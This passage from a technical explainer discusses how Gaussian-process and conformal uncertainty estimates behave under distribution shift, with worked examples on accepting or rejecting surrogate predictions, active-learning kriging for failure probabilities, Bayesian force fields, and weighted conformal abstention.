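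Zheng and colleagues point out that the two models also differ in their inducing points and in how they set the kernel parameters, so the sampling may not be the whole cause. They also had no test images from the three training hospitals, so the experiment does not show how much the move to a new hospital worsened calibration. The experiment measured class probabilities, so it gives no direct evidence about intervals.

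Conformal calibration without a GP can fail just as badly. *SteelAgent* (2026) predicts the tensile strength of steel using conformalized quantile regression on boosted trees. When the test data came from a source not used in training or calibration, coverage was about 38%, which is 52.4 percentage points below the nominal 90%.

### What nobody has measured

None of these studies includes stochastic kriging, and there appears to be no published test of its interval coverage under a designed shift, with or without neural networks supplying the parameters. The version with networks resembles the car surrogate more than the GP in the engineering benchmark, because network outputs set the width of its intervals.

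With a noisy simulator, the model must extrapolate the noise level as well as the mean. In the single-server queue described earlier, with runs of 10,000 service times, the standard deviation of one run is 0.42 when the server is busy 80% of the time and 1.85 at 90%. Suppose the training loads stop at 80% and the network predicts the same noise at higher loads as it does at 80%. Even if the predicted mean at 90% is exactly right, a nominal 95% interval for one new run would contain only about 35% of runs, assuming normal noise. If the predicted mean also stays at its 80% value, the interval would contain about 1%.

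An analyst could apply the benchmark's three levels to this queue by drawing the loads at random for the first, skewing them towards low values for the second and cutting them off at 80% for the third. Because the mean response has an exact formula, the analyst could score the intervals for the mean against noise-free test values, and score the intervals for a single run separately. Stochastic kriging with the covariate in its kernel would be the natural comparison.

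Several gaps remain for ordinary GPs too. Each data set in the benchmark has one cut-off, so the results do not show how quickly coverage falls as new cases move further beyond it. Lawal and colleagues' ensemble had its widest intervals where its errors were largest, but they did not test whether rescaling its standard deviations would have restored coverage. Tangsali and colleagues have not yet tried conformal prediction on their surrogates.

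## How can the variance decide which predictions to accept?

An engineer can accept a surrogate's prediction, run the real simulator instead, or decline to predict. A threshold on the variance can automate that choice. The intervals in the shift tests were often too narrow on unfamiliar cases, but the variance could still guide the choice if larger standard deviations go with larger errors.

### Ranking errors and sizing intervals

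Suppose a surrogate gives 95% intervals for the outputs of six designs, and we later learn the actual errors.

| Design | Standard deviation | Actual error | Half-width of interval | Half-width after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| D | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.78 | 1.57 |
| E | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| F | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.18 | 2.35 |

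None of the six intervals contains the true output. If the engineer doubles every standard deviation, all six do. But if she can run the simulator on only two designs and chooses those with the largest standard deviations, she picks E and F either way. The root mean squared error is 1.14 over all six designs and 0.77 over the other four. A surrogate that gave every design a standard deviation of 0.9 would also produce six intervals that contain the true output, but it would give her no basis for choosing which designs to simulate.

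The scale matters again if she uses a fixed threshold. A rule that accepts standard deviations below 0.35 accepts three designs before the doubling and one after it. Suppose a simulator run costs \$100 and a prediction error costs \$400 times its square. Running the simulator then has the lower expected cost when the standard deviation exceeds 0.5. If the stated standard deviations are half the true ones, she accepts a prediction with a stated standard deviation of 0.49 to save \$100, although its expected loss is \$384.

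The engineering benchmark of Lawal and colleagues includes both kinds of surrogate. Under hard shift, the width of the ensemble's intervals had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the size of its errors, although the intervals contained only 60% of the outputs. Plain split conformal intervals have a constant width, so their correlation was about zero and no rescaling could make them useful for choosing which predictions to accept.

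### Running the simulator near a failure boundary

Structural engineers often need the probability that a design fails. They define the simulator's output so that zero or less means failure, run it on random inputs drawn from the distribution they expect in use, and count the share that fail. If one input in 200 fails, they need about 80,000 runs to get a standard error equal to 5% of the failure probability.

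Echard, Gayton and Lemaire proposed a cheaper method in 2011, called AK-MCS (active-learning kriging with Monte Carlo simulation). The engineer

1. draws a large population of random inputs and runs the simulator at a few of them,
2. fits a kriging model and predicts the output at every input in the population,
3. computes $U(x) = |m(x)|/s(x)$ for each input, the number of standard deviations between the prediction and the failure boundary,
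4. runs the simulator at the input with the smallest $U$ and refits the model,
5. repeats this until the smallest $U$ is at least 2, and
6. reports the share of the population with a predicted output of zero or less.

*CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023) explains that, at $U=2$, the GP gives a probability of 0.023 that the prediction has the wrong sign. The engineer enlarges the population if it contains too few failures for a precise estimate.

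The method only needs each prediction to have the correct sign. An input with a prediction of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 has a $U$ of 3, so the engineer doesn't simulate it. An input with a prediction of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a $U$ of 1, so she simulates it even though its variance is smaller. If all the standard deviations are half what they should be, every $U$ doubles. The method still chooses the same next input, but it stops too early, when the correct $U$ is only 1 and the probability of a wrong sign is 16%.

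Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026), in *AK-MCS-C2*, compared this rule with two others, using populations of 10,000 inputs, 20 initial runs and 50 repetitions. The first, the expected feasibility function, scores each input by how close its output is likely to be to the boundary, and the search stops when the highest score is at most 0.001. The second, their own, uses the more cautious version of the Jackknife+ intervals described earlier, at the 90% level. It runs the simulator at the input with the widest interval among those that contain zero. The share of inputs whose whole interval lies below zero is a lower bound on the failure probability, and the share whose interval reaches below zero is an upper bound. The search stops when these bounds differ by at most 0.001.

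Each cell gives the median error in the failure probability, followed by the median number of simulator runs.

| Test problem (failure probability) | $U$ rule | Expected feasibility | Conformal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ways to fail, easier version (0.45%) | −0.2%, 59 | +2.0%, 51 | +0.9%, 66 |
| Four ways to fail, harder version (0.22%) | −8.1%, 47 | −3.6%, 47 | −5.8%, 53 |
| Many separate failure regions (7.3%) | −25.7%, 409 | +0.7%, 564 | −0.3%, 541 |
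| Oscillator with six inputs (3.9%) | −1.7%, 118 | +5.5%, 32 | −1.5%, 105 |

The $U$ rule worked well on three of the problems, with fewer than 120 runs instead of 10,000. It did not work when the failing inputs lay in many separate regions. The GP had small standard deviations in regions it had not explored properly, so $U$ exceeded 2 at inputs that fail.

The expected feasibility rule stopped too early on the oscillator. Its score, unlike $U$, has the same units as the output, so a threshold of 0.001 is stricter when the output is in millimetres than when it is in metres.

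The conformal rule never failed badly, but its coverage guarantee can't by itself limit the error in the failure probability. Intervals with 90% coverage may miss the output at 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs, while only about 45 inputs lead to failure in the easier four-branch problem. Choosing each run from earlier results also breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee relies on. The cautious intervals still ended with 89% to 97% coverage, but coverage of the ordinary Jackknife+ intervals fell to between 74% and 80% on three of the four problems.

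### Failures that the stopping rule cannot see

Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, studied systems that fail when any one of several components fails, each with its own region of failing inputs. The study's stopping rule adds up the GP's probabilities of a wrong sign over the whole population and divides by the number of predicted failures $\hat N_f$:

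$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\hat N_f}\sum_{x}\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m(x)|}{s(x)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The search stops when this estimated error is at most 2% in two consecutive rounds, or when the budget runs out.

In 198 runs, the surrogate's estimate of at least one region's probability was off by more than a factor of two. All 198 runs underestimated the total failure probability. Of these, 181 used up their budget without meeting the stopping rule. The other 17 met it, with estimates between 0.38 and 0.89 times the reference value.

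Suppose a population contains 45 failing inputs, and the GP has found 30 of them. At each of the other 15, it predicts an output of 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The GP therefore gives each of these predictions a 0.00135 probability of having the wrong sign, and together they add only 0.07% to the estimated error. But the estimated failure probability is a third too low. The stopping rule uses the GP's variance to check the GP, so it can't detect a region where the GP is wrong but assigns a low probability to error.

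The method of searching for the next run also mattered. On three of these systems, a gradient-based search that added one run at a time left a region unlearned in 59 of 60 trials. Choosing from the random population, as AK-MCS does, left regions unlearned less often. With 100 inputs and four failure regions, the gradient search missed a region in 14 of 20 trials, while the population method never did. Yeh suggests that very good optimizers can cluster their runs near the most likely point of failure, although the study did not isolate that cause. Yeh recommends choosing from the population by default and checking each failure region separately.

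### Calling a quantum calculation when the variance is high

Molecular simulations follow the motion of atoms in tiny time steps, and each step requires the force on every atom. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, gives these forces but is slow. *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (2019) introduced FLARE, a program that predicts the forces with a GP and calls DFT only when the GP is uncertain. At each step, the program compares the function's standard deviation $s$ for every force component with a multiple $c$ of the estimated noise standard deviation $\sigma_n$, and calls DFT if

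$$s > c\,\sigma_n$$

The program then adds the atoms with the highest uncertainty to the training data, re-estimates the kernel and noise parameters, and continues the simulation. The threshold thus adapts as new arrangements of atoms appear. A possible drawback is that if the GP treats a poor fit as noise, $\sigma_n$ rises and the program calls DFT less often.

The approach can save a lot of computation. *Micron-scale heterogeneous catalysis with Bayesian force fields* (2022) reports that 575 DFT calculations were enough to train a model of hydrogen reacting on platinum. After this training, the researchers ran a simulation of half a million atoms for 24 hours, used the variance to find arrangements with high uncertainty, and trained the model on these in two further rounds.

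No standard threshold exists for accepting a prediction. *Stability, mechanisms and kinetics of emergence of Au surface reconstructions* (2023) used 0.01 in most of its simulations of gold surfaces, while *Unbiased Atomistic Predictions of Crystal Dislocation Dynamics using Bayesian Force Fields* (2024) used 0.0001 and warned that users need to test the value. Both papers define the threshold relative to the average uncertainty of the atoms in the system, so neither number can be converted directly into a force error.

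A program can avoid the threshold by adding a fixed amount of data in each round. Yu and colleagues added 1,000 points per round for the hydrogen model described earlier. Over seven rounds, the error on a fixed test set fell from 284.6 to 25.6 millielectronvolts (meV) for the lowest energy state. For the first excited state, it was 24.8 meV after three rounds and 25.8 meV after seven. Adding 7,000 points at random would also have reduced the error, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much the variance contributed.

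### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Before accepting a prediction, an engineer may want to know whether the case resembles the training data. Tangsali and colleagues scored each car or airfoil by the average standard deviation over its predicted field. From these averages they calculated the same detection score that van Amersfoort and colleagues used for images, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score based on | Airfoils at new angles | Estate cars | Notchbacks |
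|---|---|---|---|
| GP function variance | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| GP total variance | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Network with dropout | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Ensemble of five networks | not tested | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The GP function variance was the best detector for airfoils, so its ranking was useful even though the GP layer's intervals there were far too narrow. On estate cars, the ensemble detected the change much better than either GP score.

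A detection score does not give the share of unfamiliar cases that a threshold catches. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the engineer sets a threshold that stops 5% of familiar cases. The threshold then stops about 61% of unfamiliar cases at a detection score of 0.91, but only 17% at 0.68.

A prediction for an unfamiliar case can still be accurate. The GP could not distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks, but its pressure error on the notchbacks was only slightly larger, so accepting those predictions did little harm. The crash simulations described earlier are a more dangerous case, because no threshold on the standard deviation would have singled out the two runs with the largest errors.

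### Sending the doubtful cars to the solver

Tangsali and colleagues also tested how well the standard deviation picks which predictions to accept. They ranked the 100 test cars of each body style by average standard deviation for pressure and assumed that the engineer would send the highest-ranked cars to the flow solver. They computed the pressure error on the remaining cars for every possible number of solver runs, then did the same with a perfect ranking by actual error. The table gives the average gap between the two results as a share of the error with no solver runs, so zero would match the perfect ranking.

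| Method | Fastbacks | Notchbacks | Estate cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP total variance | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Network with dropout | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

The GP ranking was closest to a perfect ranking on fastbacks and furthest from it on estate cars, although the confidence intervals of several methods overlap. Tangsali and colleagues call the gain from reviewing cases this way modest. Being close to a perfect ranking does not imply a large gain, because even a perfect ranking helps little if all the cars have similar errors. The GP ranking uses the total variance, which comes mostly from the learned residual variance, so it doesn't test whether distance from the data identifies bad predictions.

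### Weighting the calibration errors

All these rules need a threshold that someone has to choose. Weighted conformal prediction derives the decision to decline from the calibration data. Split conformal prediction counts every calibration error equally, which is wrong if the new inputs have a different distribution. The weighted version counts each error in proportion to the density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

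which is large for inputs that are more common in the new conditions than in the old. At a new input $x$, the engineer takes the smallest calibration error $q$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q} w(x_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)\Big)$$

where $R_i$ is the error of calibration case $i$. The new input's own weight appears on the right because its error is unknown and could be larger than all the others.

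In the earlier example of nine calibration errors, from 0.1 to 2.0, the 80% interval was the prediction plus or minus 1.1. Suppose the new conditions are hotter. The errors of 0.5, 1.1 and 2.0 came from hot days, so they get a weight of 2, and the other six get a weight of 0.5. The calibration weights add up to 9. For a new input with a weight of 2, the weights, added from the smallest error up, must reach $0.8\times11 = 8.8$. The weights of the eight smallest errors add up to only 7, so $q$ is now 2.0. For a new input with a weight of 3, the required total is 9.6, which is more than 9, so the interval is infinite and the method abstains.

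The interval is infinite whenever the new input's weight exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the sum of the calibration weights, which is one nineteenth of the sum for a 95% interval. An input far outside the old data has a very large or infinite density ratio, so the method returns no finite interval for it.

Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas proved in 2019 that this method keeps its average coverage under covariate shift. Their guarantee requires that the engineer knows the density ratio, that the old data cover every region where new cases occur, and that the relation between input and output has not changed.

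In practice the ratio is unknown. Lawal and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the training inputs from the new ones, which doesn't require outputs for the new inputs. An input that the classifier gives a probability $p$ of being new gets a weight proportional to $p/(1-p)$, so an input with $p=0.9$ counts nine times as much as one with $p=0.5$. They used these weights with conformalized quantile regression.

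### How often the method abstains

Unequal weights also make the calibration set less informative. Lawal and colleagues measure this by the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. In the example above it is $81/13.5 = 6$, so the nine errors carry about as much information as six equally weighted ones. The table gives the results for each data set. Coverage counts only the cases that the method answered.

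| Data set | Effective sample, mild shift | Abstention, mild shift | Abstention, hard shift | Coverage, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Buildings | 12 | 54% | 100% | no answers |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht hulls | 7 | 76% | 100% | no answers |
| Ship's gas turbine | 130 | 0% | 100% | no answers |
| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| Air-quality sensor | 125 | 0% | 68% | 95% |

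Under hard shift the method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation data sets. Its coverage on the answered cases was close to 95% except for concrete, where it answered only about eight cases per run and covered 67% of them. Every older concrete sample lies outside the training ages, so the true density ratio there is infinite and the method should always abstain. It answered a few because a classifier gave them a finite weight.

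Under mild shift, the old and new inputs overlap and the method is valid in principle, but it still abstained on more than half of the cases for the buildings and the yachts. The main reason was the small effective samples rather than errors in the estimated weights. Lawal and colleagues had created the mild shift themselves for six of the data sets, so they knew the exact weights. With those weights, the method abstained on 28% of cases, compared with 26% for estimated weights, and its coverage was about the same. On the yachts, which had the fewest cases, it abstained on 31% even when the conditions had not changed.

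The weights improve coverage on the cases the method does answer. On the same six data sets under mild shift, coverage was 95% overall and 92% in the worst band, compared with 91% and 83% for the unweighted version, which answers every case.

For cases that the method declines, Lawal and colleagues suggest a conservative default, a larger engineering margin, a human reviewer or a new measurement. The engineer can run the simulator if it is available. A sensor on a city road has no simulator, so the alternative there is a certified instrument.

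### Changes that no check on the inputs can find

Weighted conformal prediction does not protect against conditional shift. If the true function changes from $1+x$ to $2+x$, as in the earlier example, and the inputs keep the same distribution, every weight is 1. The method then gives the ordinary split conformal interval, calibrated on errors from the old function. On the jet engines and the air-quality sensor, the answered cases had good coverage, but nothing guarantees this.

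Detecting such a change requires new output measurements. The GP's 95% intervals for the sensor had 71% coverage in winter. Suppose an engineer compares 20 winter predictions with a certified instrument and raises an alarm if four or more intervals miss. She would have a 1.6% chance of a false alarm if coverage were still 95%, and an 87% chance of detecting a drop to 71%. These figures assume independent errors, so she should spread the checks over several weeks instead of using 20 consecutive hours.

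If she repeats the test every week, false alarms accumulate. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a running test that avoids this when she already has a specific correction in mind. The paper considers label shift, in which some outputs become more common but the distribution of inputs for a given output stays the same. For each new outcome, she divides the probability density under the corrected prediction by the density under the GP's original prediction, and multiplies these ratios together as outcomes arrive. If the original prediction is right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. She can therefore stop and adopt the correction as soon as the product passes 20.

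For a GP, each ratio has a simple formula. If the correction is right, she needs about six outcomes on average when it moves the predictions by one standard deviation, and about 24 when it moves them by half a standard deviation.

A product above 20 means that the correction predicts better than the original model, though the size of the correction may not be exactly right. The 5% limit assumes that the GP's original intervals are calibrated. If they are too narrow, the product can exceed 20 without any shift. The test checks only the change that the engineer specified beforehand, so it may miss a different one. Lawal and colleagues point to adaptive conformal methods, which adjust the intervals as new outcomes arrive and do not need a specified change. They say it is an open question how many outcomes these methods need after a change like the sensor's first winter.
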